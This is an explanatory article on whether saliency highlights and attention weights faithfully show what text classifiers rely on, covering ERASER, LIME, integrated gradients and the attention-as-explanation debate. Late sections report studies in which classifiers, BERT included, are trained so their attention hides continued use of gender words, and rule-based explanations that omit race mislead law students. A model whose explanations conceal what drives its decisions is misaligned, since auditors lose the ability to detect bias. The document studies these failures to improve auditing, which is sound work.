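# Faithfulness and plausibility in saliency explanations of text classifiers, and the ERASER benchmark

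## What does a highlighted word in a classifier's explanation mean?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A saliency explanation gives each word a score meant to show how much it mattered to the classifier's decision, and software usually displays the scores as highlighting. Researchers have disputed for years whether the highlighted words are those the classifier relied on, or only those a person would have picked anyway. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed, as a starting point, a benchmark of shared datasets and measures that scores explanations on these two questions separately.

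### From words to a label

In the simplest classifiers, anyone can see the reasons for a decision in the arithmetic. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through a short review that calls a film hokey and its writing second-rate, but also says it was enjoyable, with a great cast and nice music. The model in the example measures six features of the review and multiplies each by a weight. In practice, a training procedure would learn the weights from labelled reviews.

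| What the model measures | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Presence of "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Presence of an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length (66 words and punctuation marks) | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

The contributions, plus a constant of 0.1, add up to about 0.83. The function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts this sum, z, into a probability of 0.70 for "positive", which leaves 0.30 for "negative".

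Someone asked to mark the reasons for the positive label would probably highlight "enjoyable", "great" and "nice", each of which adds 2.5 to the sum. But the length of the review adds 2.93, more than any single word of praise, and highlighting words can't show that. Shortening the review to nineteen words and punctuation marks, while keeping every word that the model counts, lowers the probability of "positive" to just below one half and flips the label.

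The classifiers in the dispute are mostly neural networks, for which nobody can make such a table. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the steps for BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classification. Software first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then update these vectors, and in every layer an operation called self-attention adds some information from all the other tokens to each token's vector. The final vector of a special marker at the front of the text represents the whole review. The classifier multiplies this vector by a small table of learned weights to get a score for each label. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

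After twelve rounds of mixing, the vector at the position of "great" also contains information from "cast" and "hokey". The model computes the label from the words using about 100 million learned numbers, none of which is the weight of "great". Any score for that word has to come from a further procedure, and researchers have invented many.

Classifiers of this kind are no longer the default. Jurafsky and Martin now describe prompting, or instructing a language model in ordinary language, as the most common way to use a pretrained model. Token scores are still in use, however. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers them among the current methods for explaining BERT-type models, with a fake-news detector as one example.

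### Where the scores come from

Suppose a procedure gives "enjoyable" a score of 0.31, "great" 0.24, "nice" 0.09 and "hokey" −0.12, with everything else near zero. (These numbers are invented.) A set of tokens selected as the reason for the prediction is called a rationale, and whoever builds the display chooses how many tokens to keep. If they keep the top two, the reader sees "enjoyable" and "great" in yellow. The reader can't tell from the highlighting that "enjoyable" outscored "great", or that "hokey" counted against the label.

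Attention weights are the source of highlights that takes the least extra computation, because many networks already compute them. In one common design, the network gives each token's vector a weight, with the weights summing to one, and passes the weighted average to the final step. The tokens with the largest weights then serve as the rationale. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that these weights are an incomplete measure of a token's influence in a recurrent network, which processes a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A token can affect the output through that memory as well as through attention. The weights also apply to vectors that already combine information from several words.

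The gradient of a network's output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. It is the closest equivalent in a neural network to the weights in the table above. A common score multiplies the gradient by the input value, just as the table multiplies weight by value. This score can fail when the network's output flattens out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though x alone raised the output. The same could happen with a review full of praise, if the classifier's probability is already so close to one that a small change to any single word barely moves it.

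Integrated gradients, the remedy in the same paper, adds up gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. For input number i of a network F, the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α marks how far along the path one has come. In the one-variable case the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1, the full change in the output. This holds generally: the scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′). In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every token's vector is all zeros. They concede that no real text corresponds to it, and defend it on the ground that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

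They also scored words for a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. "How many" scored highly for numeric answers, as it should, but the name "charles" triggered yes-or-no answers.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier by experiment:

1. Generate many versions of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
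2. Run the classifier on every version and record the probability it gives.
3. Weight the versions by closeness to the original, so that a review missing two words counts for more than one missing forty.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities, using the presence or absence of each word as input and allowing at most K words a non-zero weight.

The weights of that small linear model are the explanation. They describe the classifier only near one text, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is far from linear even there, no set of word weights will describe it well. Their best-known example shows why people wanted such tools. A classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right 94% of the time on held-out data, but LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared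 in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

These procedures can disagree, so a highlighted word has meaning only relative to the method that scored it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that each method has built-in choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path, or which altered texts count as close. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean an identical ordering).

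### Models that select before they predict

Every method so far takes a finished classifier and scores its input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the selection of words into the model. A generator picks words from the text, and an encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. Models with this design are called extract-then-predict models. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes the selection as a binary mask, with a one for each token kept and a zero for each token hidden.

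Nobody tells the generator which words to pick. Training minimises a cost with three terms:

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The error term trains the generator to keep the words that let the encoder predict accurately. The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. For a beer review that gives five stars for looks, the model should select a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

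Lei and colleagues tested the selections on 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96% of the words the generator selected were in the marked sentences. The figure was 81% for words chosen by attention weight and 38% for words chosen by a linear model, with all three methods selecting about the same share of the text. These figures measure agreement with people. The design also guarantees that the encoder used only the selected words, because it received no others, and DeYoung and colleagues therefore call such explanations faithful by construction. This guarantee doesn't extend to the generator, which processes the whole review, and nothing in the design explains why it kept one phrase and dropped another.

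### Highlights made by people

Human rationales, the passages that an annotator marks as support for the correct label, began as a way to train better classifiers. Labelled examples are expensive, and Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) reasoned in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* that a person who labels a film review has to find reasons for the label anyway. So they asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases that would tell someone whether to see the film. The sample highlights in the instructions included "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie".

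Zaidan and colleagues used the highlights to make copies of each training review, each with one highlighted passage deleted. They required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy, by a set margin. (ERASER later used the same deletion to test explanations.) With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators whose speed they measured.

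The highlights did this job well, though they were neither complete nor uniform. The instructions did not require annotators to mark everything and allowed them to skim a plot summary. One annotator averaged 5 passages per review and another 11. A classifier trained only on the highlighted passages did worse than one trained on the reviews with those passages cut out, so the unmarked text held plenty of usable evidence. One annotator marked a passage beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as grounds for a positive label, while another marked part of it as grounds for a negative one. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) went on to treat highlighting as a partly random process, which seems the right way to think of it.

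### Two questions about a highlight

However a highlight was produced, we can ask whether the classifier used the highlighted words. This is the question of faithfulness, which *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, meaning what the model did to reach its prediction.

Plausibility is how convincing people find the highlighted words as a reason for the label. Researchers often measure it as the overlap between those words and human rationales. "Posting" is an implausible reason to file a message under atheism, whether or not the classifier relied on it.

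## What separates a faithful explanation from a plausible one?

Many researchers who evaluated explanations in the 2010s did not say whether they were testing faithfulness or plausibility, and some treated the two as the same. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that this was dangerous and that faithfulness needed its own tests. They credited the distinction to two earlier papers.

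*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader. Simplifying an explanation counts as persuasion. For example, cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten makes it easier to read but less true to the model. Herman worried about asking people to rate explanations because people tend to trust what matches their expectations, so a method can earn better ratings by shifting its explanations towards a user's mistaken picture of the model. If researchers build on the methods that scored best, this bias accumulates.

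In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) applied the distinction to the dispute over attention weights. They argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, a faithful one, or both. They also cited researchers who value plausible explanations for their own sake. Mark Riedl, for example, compares such explanations to the stories people tell to justify past actions, which may not describe what happened in the brain.

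Lyu and colleagues give two extreme cases in which an explanation is faithful or plausible but not both. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could make sense of it. Asking people which words they would rely on, and presenting their answers as the model's reasons, would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

### Plausible but unfaithful

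Jacovi and Goldberg's first example is a program that writes explanations. Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive, and a second program, trained to imitate explanations written by people, writes that the reviewer praised the cast and the music. Its training never compared its explanations with what the classifier computed, so it could write the same explanation for a classifier that had relied on the length of the review.

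Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a related objection to a recent method from Anthropic. One copy of a language model describes an internal vector in English, and a second copy rebuilds the vector from the description. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the vector accurately. This training ties the descriptions to the model more closely than imitating human explanations would, but Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify a vector while being wrong about what the vector does.

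The more serious case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) ran a similar experiment. They built a classifier from if-then rules to decide whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail, and made sure it used race and gender. They then generated three other rule sets to explain it. Some left out race and gender, which law students had named as facts no such model should use. Some included earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had named as the most relevant facts. Each of 41 law students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough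 to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender included? | Jail terms and missed court dates included? | Same decision as the classifier | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very wide. It appeared even though the students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. The misleading rules could match the classifier so closely because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender.

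### Faithful but implausible

A classifier can also rely on patterns that no person would accept as reasons. In one experiment, *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) added punctuation marks to the training texts according to their labels and left the test texts unchanged. The marks don't change what a sentence means, but they give the model a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data and fails elsewhere.

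If a classifier learns to rely on a punctuation mark, a faithful explanation highlights that mark. Most readers would probably blame the explanation, even though the fault is in the classifier. But sometimes the explanation is at fault. Lyu and colleagues point out that a highlight on "the" instead of "awesome" may mean that the model relies on "the", or that it relies on "awesome" and the explanation is wrong. Readers can't tell which from the highlight alone. A developer who discards odd-looking explanations may therefore miss a bug that they would have exposed.

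### Can people judge faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines tell researchers to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests. Their argument is short:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person has to compare it with how the model reached its prediction.
2. People don't know how the model reached its prediction. If they did, they wouldn't need the explanation.
3. So people who rate an explanation are rating how convincing it looks, which is plausibility.

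It follows that nobody can collect a training set of explanations that people have labelled faithful or unfaithful, either.

They also rule out tests that use gold labels, the answers that annotators supplied as correct. An explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as on its correct predictions, but a test built on gold labels favours methods that give good reasons for the right answer, whether or not the model used those reasons.

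The second premise is false when researchers plant the rule that determines the label. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) enlarged datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments by 20% each with altered copies. They inserted into each copy an invented token, absent from the original data, that determined its label. On test texts that all contained such a token, BERT classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets got at least 99.7% right, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets must therefore have used the token, so a faithful highlight has to include it.

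Anyone who knows the planted rule can now check an explanation by comparing it with what the model is known to do. A computer can make this comparison just as well, and it doesn't matter whether the highlight looks sensible. The argument therefore applies only to people who don't know the model's rule, since they can't measure faithfulness. The ban on gold labels must also be narrowed, because the token determines the correct label in the altered texts, and accuracy on those labels is the evidence that the classifier learned the rule.

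Most classifiers that people want explained have no planted rule, so the second premise holds again. Lyu and colleagues consider known-answer tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method that finds a simple planted rule may still miss what a model learns from ordinary data.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that researchers should test models described as "inherently interpretable" like any others, since attention had that reputation before experiments cast doubt on it. Claims that an explanation is "faithful by construction" need checking too. Their other warning is that better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful explanation can still be useful, as in their thought experiment about heat maps (highlights shaded by score).

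### When do two models reason alike?

Because human judgement is excluded, a test of faithfulness has to compare explanations with the model's behaviour. This requires some idea of what a model's reasoning process is and when two such processes are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition, but they identified three assumptions behind the existing tests, which they described without defending.

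The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions must be unfaithful. This reasoning played a part in the dispute over attention weights. The assumption also implies that an explanation that can make predictions itself, like the bail rules, is unfaithful if its predictions differ from the model's.

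Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a classifier's predictions without being faithful to it. If a permitted feature and a forbidden one always have the same value, a classifier that predicts 1 when the forbidden feature is at least zero will agree on every case with an explanation that applies the same rule to the permitted feature. Lyu and colleagues give a more familiar counterexample, sorting programs that return the same list by entirely different steps.

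Trained networks, too, can reach the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59, as hours wrap around at 12. The networks placed the numbers around a circle. Some then added the two angles, as a clock hand at 10 moves to 1 after three hours. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers and worked out the answer from the slice of the circle it fell in. The midpoint method can be recognised because the network's score for the right answer drops when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, which puts their midpoint near the centre, where all the slices meet. Small changes in the network's design determined which method it learned.

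McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that both methods carry out the same, more abstract procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number the groups agree on. They compared the two methods to a search algorithm that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue.

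Both papers can be right, because whether two models reason alike depends on how detailed the description of their reasoning is. A test that relies on the model assumption therefore has to specify the level of detail first. A description too coarse to distinguish race from the facts that stand in for it would not help the judge.

### Do similar texts get similar treatment?

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if its highlights change substantially when a small edit to the input leaves the prediction unchanged.

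Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of a cat that differ only in the length of the fur. A model could label both "cat" with the same confidence, using body shape in one and the ears in the other. Text classifiers seem to do something similar. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of the review when it contained an explicit rating such as "7 / 10". Adding that rating to a favourable review hardly changes the text, and the prediction stays positive, but it may now be based on the rating. A saliency method that correctly moved its highlight from "enjoyable" to "7 / 10" would fail the test.

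The assumption is also hard to apply to language, because one cannot change a word very slightly the way one can brighten a pixel. Even a close synonym may have quite a different vector inside the model.

### What deletion tests take for granted

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest. The logistic regression model at the start of the previous section satisfies this, at least until it converts the sum into a probability, because each positive word adds the same amount whatever the other words are.

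Bastings and colleagues planted a rule that depends on word order. They inserted two invented tokens, A and B, into the same text. The label was negative if A came before B and positive if B came before A. Neither token predicted the label alone. Swapping them flips the label without adding or removing a word, so no pair of fixed scores for A and B can express the rule. Highlighting both tokens would correctly identify the words that mattered but wouldn't show that their order determined the label.

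Erasure tests delete tokens and record the change in the model's output. They assume that if an explanation is faithful, deleting a word it ranks as important should change the prediction, and deleting a low-ranked word should not. Jacovi and Goldberg group ERASER's two erasure measures with these tests. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept.

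An example shows why independence matters. Suppose a classifier gives any review that contains at least one of the words "superb" and "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and any other review 0.40. One review contains both words.

| Deleted | Probability of "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.95 | 0 |
| "excellent" | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.55 |

If the two words contributed independently, deleting both would cause a fall equal to the sum of the separate falls, which is zero. An explanation that highlights only "superb" gets the worst possible result when we delete that word, even though the classifier responds to it. Deleting the words together reveals the effect, but the tester has to know which words to group, and a text of twenty tokens has over a million possible groups. Measures that delete a whole rationale at once account for interactions within the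 rationale, but not between the rationale and the rest of the text.

BERT and similar networks mix information between tokens, so removing one word also changes the vectors of all the others. The resulting change in the output may therefore not be due to the removed word alone.

### From yes or no to a matter of degree

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was not faithful, by finding a case where it violated one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail such a test eventually, and called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They reasoned that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. Twenty token scores can't reproduce everything that a network like BERT computes, so the explanation will diverge from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and one such input is enough for the method to fail.

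Losing information does not necessarily make an explanation fail, because a short account can leave out most of what happened and still be true. In an extract-then-predict model, for example, it is true that the second part of the model received only the selected words. The argument from lost information works against explanations offered as complete accounts of the model's reasoning, but highlights rarely come with a statement of how much they are meant to cover.

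Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, so that researchers could say when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The degree might vary by model and task, with a method doing well on film reviews and badly on question answering. It might also vary by input, so that a user could rely on the explanation of one prediction but not another. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition to others.

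Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, spell out what such a definition has to settle for tests that feed a fixed model altered inputs:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original;
- which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- how to combine the results into one number.

The general idea of accuracy leaves all of these choices open, and different choices can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choices must be justified by the setting where people will use the explanation. They note that Jacovi and Goldberg themselves, in later work on what people read into highlights, called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still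 describes faithfulness as an open validation problem for language models, with conclusions that can vary by task or model.

A graded measure also needs a threshold, which depends on the use. A developer looking for shortcuts can work with a method that finds most of them. But in the bail experiment, the explanation that misled the most students left out race, even though it agreed with the classifier on 98.2% of cases, which would be a high grade on almost any scale.

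## Do attention weights show what a classifier relied on?

By 2019, researchers commonly displayed attention weights as explanations and assumed that the words with the largest weights were responsible for the label. Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of this assumption, so they ran one in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and found little support for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that part of the test was unfair.

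Most of the classifiers in these experiments were recurrent networks with one attention layer near the end. An encoder reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, and the network classifies the text from the attention-weighted sum

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

where h₁ is the vector at the first word, α₁ is its weight and T is the number of words.

### Attention compared with other scores

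If attention weights are faithful, Jain and Wallace reasoned, they should rank the words of a text much as other measures of importance do. They compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. A word's leave-one-out score is the change in the output after deleting that word alone. To compare two rankings, they looked at every pair of words and computed Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

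A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. At 0.4, the two rankings agree on the order of 70% of pairs.

The table gives the average τ for six of their datasets, with a range where the average differs between the two labels. The last column is for a simpler network that computes each word's vector from that word alone.

| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, no mixing between words |
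|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20News) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes (Diabetes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia (Anemia) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

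Jain and Wallace suspected that the encoder makes attention weights an unreliable guide to which words the classifier relied on. In the recurrent network, every word can influence every vector, but a heat map shows each vector's weight as if it belonged to a single word.

They also considered whether noise could lower τ, since a long text contains many irrelevant words whose order is close to random. But gradients and leave-one-out scores also rank these words, and on nearly every dataset they agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention. The average gap in τ was more than 0.2.

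Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing, but Jain and Wallace themselves acknowledged that neither comparison score is the ground truth about the model. Saliency methods also often disagree with one another, so a low τ shows that attention measures something different from gradients, but not which is closer to what the model did.

### Changing the weights

Jain and Wallace then asked whether a prediction would change if the attention weights did. In one example, a reviewer called a film a waste of time. The classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heat map highlighted "waste". With a different set of weights that highlighted "was", the probability was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

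They produced alternative weights in two ways. One was to shuffle the original weights among the words 100 times and record the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for this review. Many other texts showed little change too, even when a single word had held a large share of the attention. The other was a search, run separately on each text, for the weights α̃ that differed most from the original weights α:

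maximise JSD(α̃, α), while the output changes by at most 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when they fall on entirely different words. The search often reached a JSD close to that maximum.

The hospital notes about diabetes were an exception. When the classifier predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction substantially, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these notes are almost enough to determine the diagnosis, so the classifier needs to attend to them.

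Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test, which left out the encoder and checked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect on the decision. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink in a way that never occurred during training.

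Removing the vector with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights carry information. But in recurrent models that weigh whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted label in 84% to 90% of the test texts. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread across a text. For instance, a question about sports may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify its topic.

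They therefore removed vectors one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the label flipped. With a good ranking, the label should flip after few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with three alternatives: a random order, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and ranking by the product of gradient and weight.

Their 16 models with encoders covered four datasets, attention over words or over sentences, and two kinds of encoder, a recurrent one and a convolutional one that mixes in only the two neighbours on either side. In ten of the 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

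The recurrent models with attention over individual words often kept the same label until a large fraction of the text was removed. Serrano and Smith counted this against attention too, because an explanation hundreds of words long is not useful. But if a text repeats its evidence, any ranking would require many removals to change the label. The comparison with gradients is better evidence against attention, since the repetition affected both rankings.

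Labels flipped much sooner with convolutional encoders, and sooner still in models with no encoder. In the models without encoders, ranking the vectors by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. Jain and Wallace's table shows a similar contrast, and together the two studies are good evidence that mixing within the encoder causes much of the problem.

### Weights the model would never compute

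Wiegreffe and Pinter objected mainly to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights. The component that computes a classifier's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and inserted weights they had optimised separately for each text. They did not show that any single model would produce such weights across a dataset.

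The average IMDb review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to a single number. Many ways of weighting 179 vectors lead to the same number, so it isn't surprising that a search finds one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false. This seems right if the explanation only reports the weights the classifier used, since that report is true whatever other weights would have done. But a heat map also suggests that the review was classified as negative *because* the weight fell on "waste". That causal claim, which Jain and Wallace were attacking, fails if the weight could have fallen on "was" with the same result.

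Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed replacing the search with tests that keep the model intact. They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word the same weight. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct (1 is perfect). Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped both news datasets from further tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The result also helps explain why shuffling the weights had so little effect, at least on those datasets.

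Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight more models that differed only in their random seed. The weights stayed fairly similar across models on SST but varied widely for hospital notes without diabetes. This variation makes the very different alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less impressive.

Finally, they trained whole models to be adversaries. An adversary had to imitate the original model's predictions while moving its attention as far from the original as possible, by minimising

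difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ pushes the attention further away. The adversary has one set of parameters for all texts, so its attention weights come from a real model.

The adversaries succeeded, though less dramatically than the search. On IMDb, one reached an F1 of 0.906, level with the original model's, with an average JSD of 0.405 between its attention and the original's. On SST, the attention could differ from the original's by almost any amount without making the predictions less similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate. But they confirmed that alternatives exist for some tasks, and said this was a reason for caution for anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention.

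### Are the weights useful to another model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test is the best evidence that learned weights are not arbitrary. They built a diagnostic network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, then combines the results using weights supplied from outside the network. It should classify well if those weights favour informative words. The table gives its F1 with four kinds of weights.

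| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights worked better than weights the diagnostic network learned for itself. The adversary's weights worked poorly except on Anemia, where they tied with the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the tie to the dataset's large share of positive examples and to the few telling words those examples tend to contain. The adversary's attention also stayed closer to the original on Anemia than on the other datasets.

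This test measures whether the weights help a different network find the right label, not whether the original model relied on the highlighted words. Weights that are high for generally informative words would pass even if the original model had used something else.

With this setting of λ, the adversary had an F1 of 0.905 on IMDb, as good as an ordinary model. When the diagnostic network used the adversary's weights, its F1 was 0.700, lower than with equal weights. So a model can classify reviews well while its attention is on words that are little help in predicting the label. Its encoder has probably moved the useful information into the vectors at those words, which the diagnostic network doesn't have access to. Wiegreffe and Pinter present the low score as a defence of ordinary attention, but it also shows that a heat map may mislead someone who doesn't know how the model was trained.

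### Attention that hides what a model uses

A developer could exploit this. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Most of the surgeons were men, and the researchers discarded most of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender an even better clue. They then declared words such as "she" and "Mr." impermissible and added a penalty to the training objective:

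penalty = −λ log(1 − share of attention on impermissible words)

The penalty is zero when those words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches one. It does nothing to stop the classifier from using the words.

Training a recurrent classifier to attend less to gender words cut their share of its attention from 50.3% to 0.08%, while its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A classifier that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the first classifier must still have been using them. The same training worked on BERT. It failed only when the words to be ignored were an entire film-review sentence and the classifier was one of the smaller networks, which lost accuracy along with the attention. BERT kept its accuracy in that case.

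Pruthi and colleagues also found how some of the classifiers did this. The recurrent network passes information to neighbouring vectors before the attention layer. On a task where pronouns alone determined the label, they set the pronouns' weights to zero after training, and the network still got more than 99% of the answers right. A simpler network with no encoder can't pass information along, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead lengthened the vectors of the impermissible words. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much to the sum as a weight of 1 on the original vector.

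Three graduate students judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention, and for none when they came from manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, giving the manipulated ones 2.67 out of 4, close to the 3.00 for ordinary attention. Three people is a very small sample, but the result resembles the bail experiment, in which law students trusted explanations that left out race.

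An auditor therefore can't rule out that a model uses gender just because its attention on gender words is low, but this evidence doesn't show that ordinary training produces deceptive attention.

### Attention trained on human highlights

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) addressed misplaced attention by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the weights towards the words in human rationales. Their classifier had to identify how one party in a sentence regards or affects another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the word "hurt" determines the relation between the two parties, but ordinary attention fell on "Medicare".

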